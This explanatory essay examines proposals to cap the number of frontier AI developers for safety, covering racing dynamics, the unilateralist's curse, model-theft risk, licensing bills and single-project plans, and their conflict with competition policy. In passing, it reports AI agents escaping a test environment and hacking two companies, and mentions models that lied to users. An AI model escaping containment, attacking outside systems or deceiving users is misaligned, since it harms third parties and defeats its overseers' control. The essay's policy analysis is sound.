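# Limiting the number of frontier AI developers for safety, and the conflict with competition policy

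## What it means to limit the number of frontier developers

A handful of organisations train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some people who worry about the dangers of these models want public policy to keep that group small or shrink it. They argue that a few developers can monitor one another and reach agreements, whereas many developers will race to the bottom, each cutting precautions for fear of losing the lead. This position conflicts with competition policy (antitrust, in American usage), the laws and public measures that protect rivalry between firms, under which a fall in the number of rivals is usually considered harmful.

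A frontier developer is a company or state project that can train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A numerical limit is any measure meant to keep the number of such developers small.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Which companies count as frontier developers depends largely on how near the frontier they must be. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, has no formal criterion for choosing the companies in its database. According to its *AI Companies Documentation*, staff look for models near the frontier or for commercial importance.

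If only the developers closest to the lead count as frontier developers, there were three in November 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 points and Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon just behind with 60. Three weeks earlier there were only two, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had found Anthropic and OpenAI in all of the top five places and Google's best model eight points behind the leading model.

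Commentators often still count two frontier developers, though perhaps not the same two. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, means Anthropic and OpenAI. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, may mean Anthropic and Google, since the article opens with a photograph of those two companies' leaders and has a summary line about OpenAI's trouble raising money.

Developers a few months behind are harder to count. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points is roughly six months. In its table of models released up to mid-June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 161. Google and Meta were six or seven points lower, or a little under six months behind. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot were seven to nine months behind, while DeepSeek,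 also Chinese, and Elon Musk's xAI were ten or eleven months behind. By this estimate, four developers were within six months of the lead and nine were within a year.

Those figures are uncertain. Each score has a margin of error of several points, enough to change the order in the middle of the list. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and sees some evidence that this is more common with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Some of the Chinese followers may therefore be further behind than their scores suggest. People who vote on chatbots' answers also rank the companies differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts six companies in the top tier of one such poll in March, with xAI in second place, though it is last of the nine on Epoch's scale.

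Frontier developers can also be counted by computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) treats five companies as the frontier by this measure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most, equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI) had the least, about 0.6 million. The five are not wholly separate rivals, since SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

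The loosest definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has trained a very large model. Epoch AI lists 33 models, from twelve developers, that probably took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train. The list dates from mid-2025, so the current count is at least twelve.

| Definition of "frontier" | Number | Developers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the best score, November 2026 | 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Artificial Analysis |
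| Most computing power, end of 2025 | 5 | The same three, Meta, xAI | Epoch AI |
| Top tier in user votes, March 2026 | 6 | Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek | Stanford HAI |
| Within about a year of the lead, mid-2026 | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, xAI | Epoch AI |
| Any model above 10²⁵ operations, mid-2025 | 12 or more | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei, Aramco | Epoch AI |

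The last row matters because legislators use thresholds of this kind. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. But training size is a poor guide to which developers are near the lead. A threshold based on it includes Aramco, the Saudi oil company, and can miss DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro model came within a year of the lead with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold.

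The evidence therefore best supports a count of three leading developers in late 2026, with about six more within roughly a year of them. All nine are companies rather than state projects. The count is least certain for the developers furthest behind. On the harder tests Artificial Analysis introduced in October, the best open-weight models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32, while the leading model scored 58.

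### Fewer, slower, or cooperating

People who talk about "reining in the race" may mean having fewer developers, pacing, or cooperation. Pacing slows how fast frontier capabilities improve without fixing the number of developers. Cooperation means the existing developers work together, for instance by sharing test results or agreeing on common safeguards.

Limiting the number of frontier developers is different from slowing development or getting developers to cooperate. Suppose two of five developers merge, pool their chips and staff, and finish their next model sooner than either could have alone. There are now four developers and development is faster, but the four have not agreed on anything. If the five stay separate and a government makes each of them wait six months between large training runs, progress slows, but there are still five firms and they don't need to communicate with each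 other. If no government intervenes and the five promise to warn each other of dangerous behaviour found in testing, they are cooperating, but their number and pace have not changed.

In the summer of 2026, frontier development appeared to slow without a limit on the number of developers. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought that the frontier had more or less paused, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The two measures then under discussion would not cap the number of developers. One was a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and the other was a standards body to test them, proposed by Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

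People confuse the three because many hope that having fewer developers will make agreement easier, and that agreement will let them slow down. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short essay from the research group AI Impacts, recommends that AI companies "merge or cooperate with their competitors", as though either would be enough. Perhaps either would, but each step depends on how companies behave, and the merger in the example above is a counterexample.

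### How a government or an industry could hold the number down

There are five main levers:

- Existing developers could merge, a course that AI Impacts favours for direct competitors but not for a developer and its chip supplier.
- A government could require a licence to train models above a certain size or capability, and grant only a few.
- Governments or chip makers could decide who gets large amounts of computing power, although the best-equipped five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the controls would have to reach a great many other owners.
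- Developers that accept strict safety rules could form a coalition and reserve benefits for its members, such as shared research or early access to chips, so that non-members fall behind.
- Governments could forbid frontier training everywhere except in a single project, one national or international organisation that alone may develop the most capable AI.

Market forces already tend to keep the number of frontier developers small, and a numerical limit would add to that tendency. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain that training a leading model costs a great deal but serving one more customer costs very little, so the average cost falls as the customer base grows and the biggest seller has the advantage. Skilled staff, data and chips are also scarce. These are barriers to entry, meaning costs or rules that a newcomer must overcome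 and that existing firms do not face to the same degree. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few producers at the frontier and intense competition behind it, which is fairly close to the situation three years later.

### Entrenchment by accident and by design

Entrenchment is the lasting protection of existing developers from new or growing rivals. Almost any safety rule causes a little of it, because start-ups, unlike companies with billions in revenue, cannot hire a compliance department. Legislators mostly regard this as a drawback and try to keep it small.

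California's SB 53, for example, does not cap the number of frontier developers and was not written to keep newcomers out. It covers any company that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above its computing threshold, but its compliance duties fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, which would lower a barrier to entry. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that as computing gets cheaper, more models may cross the threshold and bring more developers under the law.

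AI Impacts, by contrast, reasons that if fewer competitors means less of a race, then the policy's benefit comes from having fewer competitors, and barriers to entry are how it achieves that.

The two positions differ in how their supporters would react if a newcomer found a cheap way to meet every safety requirement in full. People who merely tolerate entrenchment as a side effect of safety rules should be pleased, since the world has gained another careful developer. People who want a small field would see the policy as inadequate and look for another way to keep newcomers out. Legislators can use exemptions or subsidies to reduce entrenchment without giving up the goal of safety, but if the goal is exclusion, every exemption undermines it.

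It is more useful to look at whether a rule leaves newcomers an affordable way to enter the market than at the motives its supporters state. A company that wants protection from rivals has every reason to ask for it on safety grounds. Vipra and Korinek warn that established AI companies may lobby for rules that suit them, and that concentration may bring regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they oversee.

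### Why competition policy starts from the opposite presumption

Competition policy exists because a seller without rivals can charge more, supply less and neglect quality. Rivals make this harder and push one another to invent. Competition authorities therefore presume that more rivals are better, and are suspicious of mergers and agreements between direct competitors. Many defenders of this presumption also see a political benefit in competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the chief antitrust official at the US Justice Department, who called competition "good for our democracy" and said that efforts to improve safety need not come at its expense. But the presumption depends, as AI Impacts points out, on faster progress and greater output being good. Hardly anyone would dispute that for most products, but people who think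 the next generation of AI models could cause a catastrophe do dispute it for AI. If they are right, the pressure to move fast that competition policy protects is part of the danger.

### The positions, and what divides them

Five groups take part in the dispute. Advocates of a smaller field want fewer frontier developers and accept, or seek, the entrenchment of those that remain. Competition lawyers reply that developers can cooperate on safety while still competing, and that cartels often justify themselves by claiming a public benefit. A third group fears power concentration, in which a few people or organisations gain control over others that existing checks cannot undo, and counts a field of one or two developers among the dangers. Economists of innovation worry that barriers to entry keep out newcomers with different ideas, including safer designs. Advocates of pacing share the first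 group's alarm about the speed of development but would slow the leading developers rather than limit how many there are.

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much economic benefit or political freedom to risk for a lower chance of disaster. But much of it is about two questions of fact: whether having fewer developers lowers the danger, and whether anyone can keep the number down. On the first, Vipra and Korinek list considerations on both sides. A dominant firm may take more account of the harm its models could do, but a whole economy that relies on one or two models shares their faults. On the second, a limit doesn't bind developers outside its reach, such as a foreign company or a group that builds on open-weight models, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A numerical limit makes sense only if the answer to both questions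 is yes. If a smaller field is safer but nobody can keep it small, the limit holds back the developers who obey it while the others continue.

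## The case that fewer developers are safer

Advocates of having fewer frontier developers give five reasons. Companies feel less pressure to cut precautions, they can reach and police agreements more easily, fewer teams are in a position to make a disastrous mistake, thieves have fewer places to steal models from, and a developer with a long lead can use some of that time for safety work. A reader can accept some of these reasons without the others, and some are much stronger than others.

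### Less pressure to cut precautions

Safety work takes time and sometimes reduces performance. A developer with a close rival may also lose customers, investors and influence over how the technology develops, so it has a reason to skip tests it would otherwise run. The legal publication Lawfare cites Amanda Askell, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Askell's co-authors, who called this a collective action problem. All the developers would be better off if they all cooperated, but each thinks it will do better by defecting. Good intentions don't remove this pressure, because a developer that believes it is more careful than its competitors can conclude that it should keep competing.

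AI Impacts relies on a weaker premise, which is harder to dispute. Its essay leaves open whether the incentives make AI development a race. But companies that believe they are in a race may speed up even if they are not, and they would be less likely to believe it if they had few or no competitors.

But a limit reduces competition only among the developers it covers. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Merging every American developer into one would leave the pressure from Chinese competition in place.

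Competition may also improve safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines a plan to merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) into one project. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. They also expect some racing between teams inside a single project.

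When the same paper was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the researcher Aaron Scher replied that the past year had brought no sign of this race to the top. Companies had published safety research, but mostly of kinds with no direct use in their products, and some developers had no policy on when to stop scaling up. A later commenter said that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, including the commenter, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumer pressure.

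### Easier agreement and easier detection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that the more competitors there are near the frontier, the harder it is for all of them to agree not to race. He also thought that a large enough pool would contain at least one team willing to build superintelligent AI without adequate safeguards. If that team carries on, an agreement among the others may do little to reduce the risk.

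If developers agree to a limit, such as a ban on training above some size, each has to trust or inspect every other. The work of checking therefore grows faster than the number of developers. Three developers form three pairs, while nine, the number within about a year of the lead in mid-2026, form 36.

Having fewer projects may also make it easier for governments to halt development. A commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's paper thought a single project would be much easier to stop than many, because fewer people would need convincing, but added that a government that already regulated and oversaw many projects closely could probably pause them all.

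Counting pairs of developers measures how much work it takes to reach an agreement, but not developers' willingness to make one. Six developers under the same inspectors may reach an agreement more easily than two that distrust each other. The most difficult pair is probably the United States and China, and mergers between American companies don't make that negotiation easier.

### Fewer chances of a disastrous mistake

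Suppose that twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. If nineteen decide that the risks outweigh the benefits but one disagrees and goes ahead, the effects reach the whole world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to introduce the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more over-optimistic that member is likely to be.

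In their model, N people consider an action whose true value is negative. Each estimates the value with some random error and acts if the estimate comes out positive. If each has a probability p of wrongly getting a positive estimate, the probability that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose an action's true value is −1, and each person estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, then acts if the estimate is positive. One person acts wrongly about 16% of the time, but in a group of four, at least one does so about half the time. Everyone in the model is unbiased and wants what is best for all, so choosing well-meaning developers would not remove the problem.

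The unilateralist's curse has remedies other than shrinking the group. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should defer to a law or a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to halt recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the halt lasted until their conference at Asilomar the following year.

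Bostrom and colleagues also concede that the historical record may not favour deference, since dissidents who ignored their contemporaries brought about much of what people now call progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of their argument, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars in past centuries were so deferential that a push towards acting alone benefited them. That seems a fair answer for scientific heresy, but it is less clear how much we can learn from the record of heretics about a technology where one failure could be final.

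The curse covers decisions, such as whether to release a model that others consider too dangerous, but not accidents, which can happen to a developer whose judgment is no worse than its rivals'. Scher compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disasters, so more projects mean more draws. Scher thinks one bad draw does more harm than a good draw can repair, because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them.

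If each of n developers independently has a 5% chance of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^n, shown in the middle column of the table below. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The right-hand column assumes that half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw that would cause a disaster at all of them or none.

| Developers | All errors independent | Half the risk shared |
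|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |

Shared flaws therefore weaken the case for a small number of developers. If developers used such similar methods that they all made the same errors, ten would be no more dangerous than one. In practice, they would probably share some errors. Bostrom warned that AIs built from the same template might all contain the same control flaw, and that publishing code and algorithms would make this more common. He gave this as a reason not to count on many AIs keeping one another in check, but it also means that extra developers add less risk than the simple formula implies.

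The formula also assumes that each developer's risk stays the same as the number of developers changes, but it probably wouldn't. A sole developer might be more careful because it has no one to race, or less careful because no rival is looking for its mistakes. Using the figures for independent risks, replacing five developers with one reduces the danger as long as the remaining developer's risk stays below 23%, more than four times its original level. When two developers are replaced with one, the danger rises if the remaining developer's risk doubles. The argument is therefore stronger for going from ten developers to three than for going from two to one.

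Davidson replied to Scher that one responsible developer might make the others safer. It could find a reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend, and share it. It could produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead to AIs that seek power. Or it could show that careful development is commercially viable, which would leave the others without an excuse for not doing the same. Davidson argued that closing four of the five leading companies at random would make these achievements less likely. Scher estimated that the three achievements, if they happened, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors.

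Davidson thought that the good developer matters more now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. If that is right, the same number of developers could be too few today and too many in a few years, so a fixed cap might not suit both periods.

### Fewer places to steal from

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters) gets its capabilities without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The more capable the model, the more its theft resembles the spread of a weapon.

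Hadshar and Davidson give two reasons why a single project might be harder to steal from. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one of several smaller projects, and probably access to the US government's best defences.

Scher illustrated the first reason with admittedly invented numbers. If a hacker has a 50% chance of breaking into any one project, and three projects have separate defences, the hacker will get into at least one of them about 88% of the time. If the hacker has to divide the effort, so that each attempt succeeds only 33% of the time, the overall chance is still 70%. Companies also differ in how much they care about security, and a thief can target the weakest. Another commenter added that more projects mean more people who might leak information or be spies.

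Hadshar and Davidson's replies are fairly good. One of them answered that the important question is whether every project can be secure enough, and that the US government could probably protect two to five projects to a very high standard. A single project might also be so large that it had more to defend than the companies it replaced. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 people who could leak. If the government merged them and spent heavily to beat China, the new project might have 1,000 such people. Another participant objected that a fair comparison holds total resources fixed, and that checking one set of software is then better than checking three. That is true, but governments seldom create a single project in order to keep spending level.

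The most serious reply is that a single national project would signal to China that the United States considers AGI decisive, and China might respond by trying harder and sooner to steal it, before the defences were ready. One commenter objected that a model of a given capability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it. The answer was that centralising would itself increase China's motive to steal. In Scher's example, the advantage of one project over three disappears if extra effort by the attacker raises the chance of a successful break-in from 50% to 70%.

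Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought don't settle whether a single project would reduce theft overall. They think it would be more likely to keep models from minor thieves, who would find it too hard a target, than from China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive. The security argument for having few developers is therefore stronger for theft by criminals and less capable states than for theft by China, the adversary American officials mostly talk about.

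### A lead long enough to spend

The leading AI developer can delay for safety work and stay first only if the delay is shorter than its lead. Bostrom imagines an essential safety mechanism that can be built only after the rest of an AI system works, and that takes six months to design, install and test. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but if its nearest rival is only a month behind, doing the work may let a less careful developer take the lead.

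A lead also lets a developer use safeguards that make its system worse. If the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer well ahead of the others can use it without falling behind. Bostrom thought the loss of performance might be temporary, until someone found a method of control that reduced performance less.

In mid-2026 nobody had such a lead. OpenAI and Anthropic were about level, with Google and Meta less than six months behind. If either leader had stopped for six months, the other would have moved ahead at once, and Google and Meta would have passed it by the end. A company can still pause in a close race. OpenAI stopped training its own models in July after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But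 stopping after a break-in is easier than stopping for six months because of a danger that no one has yet seen.

How much slack a leading developer has to slow down depends on its lead over second place, which the number of developers affects only indirectly. Two developers running level have no slack, while a leader two years ahead of twenty others has plenty. Merging the leading developers could create a gap by pooling their chips, so going faster now might permit going slower later. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would work between countries. China might pool its own resources in response, and a bigger organisation might be slower and less inventive. A government that had created the merged project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause.

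### Who has held this view, and how firmly

The individual mechanisms have much wider support than a numerical limit. Bostrom's 2017 paper is about openness, meaning the free publication of research and code. He objected to openness partly because it would let more developers compete closely near the end of AI development, but he called his conclusions tentative and preliminary. As remedies, he suggested giving rivals a stake in each other's success, such as by owning each other's shares or setting up joint research ventures. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a formal model and also found that extra teams can increase the danger.

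AI companies have sometimes come close to this idea themselves. AI Impacts quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who speculated that DeepMind, now part of Google, originally hoped to gather all the AI talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take their time checking the work. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI first. This would reduce the number of developers by one, though only once AGI was near.

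AI Impacts goes furthest by calling for mergers, though its essay is short and includes a large reservation. If one company controlled everything from chips to finished products, the race would be over, but everyone's safety would depend on that company being cautious.

Hadshar and Davidson, who weighed the question at greatest length, came down narrowly against a single Western project, mainly because of the power it would concentrate. They also advised readers against being very confident that centralising would be good. Davidson later became more worried about racing and wrote, in one line of a comment thread, that two projects were probably better than one and also better than six. This is perhaps the clearest endorsement of a small number of projects from someone who has studied the arguments on both sides.

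People can be alarmed about AI without wanting fewer developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also favours restraint, and counts the centralisation of AI development among its main dangers.

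### Why a barrier to entry becomes a benefit

In most industries, a newcomer benefits everyone except the existing firms. On the reasoning above, however, a new frontier developer gives the others another reason to hurry, has to be brought into any agreement and is another target for thieves. It may also shorten the leader's lead, and it could make a disastrous mistake of its own.

If nine developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 37%, and a tenth developer with the same risk raises it to 40%. If the tenth is much more careful and has a risk of only 1%, the total still rises by a little over half a percentage point. By this arithmetic, every newcomer that carries some risk makes a disaster more likely unless it also makes the others safer. On this view, high training costs, scarce chips and expensive licences help because they limit the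 number of developers without anyone having to decide which applicants to refuse.

Competition authorities usually worry more about mergers between direct competitors (horizontal integration) than about mergers between a company and its supplier (vertical integration). AI Impacts would reverse that priority for a technology that might cause human extinction. Its essay describes a hypothetical industry in which one company makes the chips, another the operating systems, a third collects data, a fourth trains the base models and a fifth adapts them for particular uses. None of the five has a competitor. If one becomes frightened and stops cooperating, the others cannot switch to another supplier, so a single cautious company can slow them all down, a check that would disappear if the five merged.

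This arrangement needs barriers to entry at every level, since a second chip maker would let the other companies bypass the first. It also gives each of the five companies a monopoly, so any of them could withhold its product for money as well as out of fear.

Barriers protect existing developers whether or not they are careful, which weakens the case for them. If one of the nine is far more reckless than the others, shutting out a careful tenth developer does much less good than reforming or removing the reckless one. Barriers also keep out any newcomer who might have made the discovery Davidson hopes for.

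### What one binding rule could do instead

Many developers under a single enforceable rule could get much of the same benefit. If the law requires every company to run the same tests, none falls behind the others by running them, and the pressure to cut precautions falls without any company leaving the market. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development if that becomes necessary. They wanted a slowdown that would apply to every company, which would also make a long lead less important because no company would need to be ahead in order to stop. But a national law cannot reduce the pressure of competition with foreign developers.

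A rule can replace negotiation between companies, although more developers still means more sites to inspect. It can also avoid the unilateralist's curse by taking the decision to release a dangerous model away from the most optimistic company.

Theft and accidents are harder to address through regulation, because it lowers the risk at each developer but leaves the number of developers unchanged. Three projects would each have to keep their chance of theft to about 21% to be as secure overall as one project with a 50% chance. If regulation cut each developer's accident risk from 5% to 1%, ten developers would together be about as dangerous as two unregulated ones. Whether the number of developers matters therefore depends mostly on how far regulation can lower the risk at each one.

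Scher doubts that ordinary regulation could lower the risk far enough. Rules strict enough to work would let a central body decide who may train which models and how, and Scher would already call that centralisation. Davidson uses the word only for a single project that does all the training. Under strict rules with several developers, a regulator can refuse permission to any of them, but no single organisation has sole control of the technology.

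## Plans that would reduce or cap the number

Proposals that would leave fewer frontier developers range from one company's promise to stand aside to a treaty under which only a single organisation could freely train the most capable models. They differ in whom they exclude, how and for how long. Some supporters want a small number of developers, while others want safety tests or a victory over China, which might reduce the number as a by-product.

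### A promise to stand aside

The mildest of these plans is OpenAI's promise, in its 2018 charter, to help a safety-conscious project with compatible values that nears AGI first instead of competing with it. OpenAI said it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead 2025). The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as a typical trigger.

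Under this promise, only OpenAI would leave the race, voluntarily and with no end date. The promise is meant to reduce the number of competitors, since the race eases only because one leaves. Felstead's own proposals, such as joint safety tests and shared computing power for safety work, would leave the companies separate.

The promise suits a race with one clear leader and one strong follower, not the three-way contest of late 2026. If OpenAI stopped competing and lent its chips to Anthropic, Google would still be competing. The charter also names no outside judge, so OpenAI's executives would have to decide that a commercial rival is both closer to success and trustworthy enough to have it.

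### Licences for powerful models

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke licences. He didn't want the rules to hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Neither proposal set a number of licences.

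Licensing caps the number of developers only if the government limits how many licences it issues. Anyone who passes the test can get a driving licence. New York City, however, has capped its taxi medallions since 1937, so a newcomer has usually had to buy one from an existing owner. The 2023 licensing proposals were closer to driving licences, but an agency could still limit the number of developers by setting vague standards, deciding slowly, or writing tests that only an established developer knows how to pass.

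The cost of compliance is probably less of a barrier than people assume, because a company that can't find, say, $20 million for a safety review can't afford to train a frontier model either. Being refused approval or delayed by a year is much more likely to keep a developer out.

By 2026 the discussion had moved from licensing developers to approving models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also asks for safeguards against political favouritism. These matter for new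 entrants because an official who can block releases can help a favoured company by blocking its rivals.

Aviation is a discouraging precedent for newcomers because Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, though this is probably due more to design costs than to certification.

### How the bills before Congress would affect newcomers

Three serious frontier AI bills were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would treat newcomers quite differently, though none explicitly caps the number of developers.

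The FRONTIER Act would burden newcomers the least. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version.

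In the July version, a developer's duties grow with its size. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it releases it, and must report serious safety incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit.
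- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain a government-licensed assessor to check continuously whether its precautions are adequate.

Newcomers start with the lightest duties, and the companies already in the lead have the heaviest. The Office of Congressman Obernolte presented this as a way to leave smaller innovators free to build. The regulator could also raise the thresholds by rule, which would exempt more companies.

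A company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a tier, so one that had spent $8 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. This helps new companies enter the market, but it will worry anyone who thinks there should be fewer rich, secretive newcomers.

The July version lets the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary can renew the final order only after making a new finding. These orders apply to established and new developers alike, although a company with only one model would have more trouble surviving 90 days without it.

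The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, is the nearest successor to the 2023 licences. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Requiring approval at that stage is especially hard on newcomers. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a newcomer has already paid for a training run and has nothing to sell. If it had borrowed $1 billion at 12% interest, a six-month wait would cost it about $60 million, and a refusal could cost it everything. Investors who can't predict the decision may not lend at all. Clear standards, even strict ones, and a deadline for decisions would remove much of this effect.

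The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November and were still seeking comments on the text, according to Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. More unusually, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop the models. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

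A limit on growth could protect the leading developers or erode their lead, depending on how CAISI wrote it. On Epoch AI's capability scale, the frontier has been rising about 14 points a year. If CAISI let every company improve by at most seven points a year, a follower ten points behind the leader would still be ten points behind a decade later, however fast it could have improved. But if CAISI set a single ceiling at the leader's current level and raised it by seven points a year, the same follower, improving at 14 points a year, would catch up in about a year and a half. Limits on inputs raise the same choice. A rule that let each company double its chips every year would preserve OpenAI's nearly threefold advantage in computing power over xAI, while a common maximum would shrink it.

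None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a newcomer might have to satisfy several regulators. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding new duties on the subjects it covered.

### A national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The measures it proposed were less drastic than that comparison suggests: long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed.

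Under that plan, suppliers would have to fill the programme's orders first, so a company without a contract might wait a long time for chips, though nobody would have to stop training models. The Commission's purpose was to reach AGI ahead of China. Any fall in the number of American developers would be a by-product and might last as long as chips were scarce.

Hadshar and Davidson examined the more drastic version, in which the government merges the developers and forbids anyone else to do the same work. Atomic energy is a precedent for this too, though the legal monopoly came after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government sole ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it. In 1954, Congress loosened the monopoly by allowing private companies to own reactors under licence.

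A government might also end up with a single project without having planned one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that if a private company is about to build AGI first, its government will step in and hastily set up its own project without other countries.

### International projects with a monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and enforce a global moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Companies could continue to build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would ever agree to this and what rules would enforce it.

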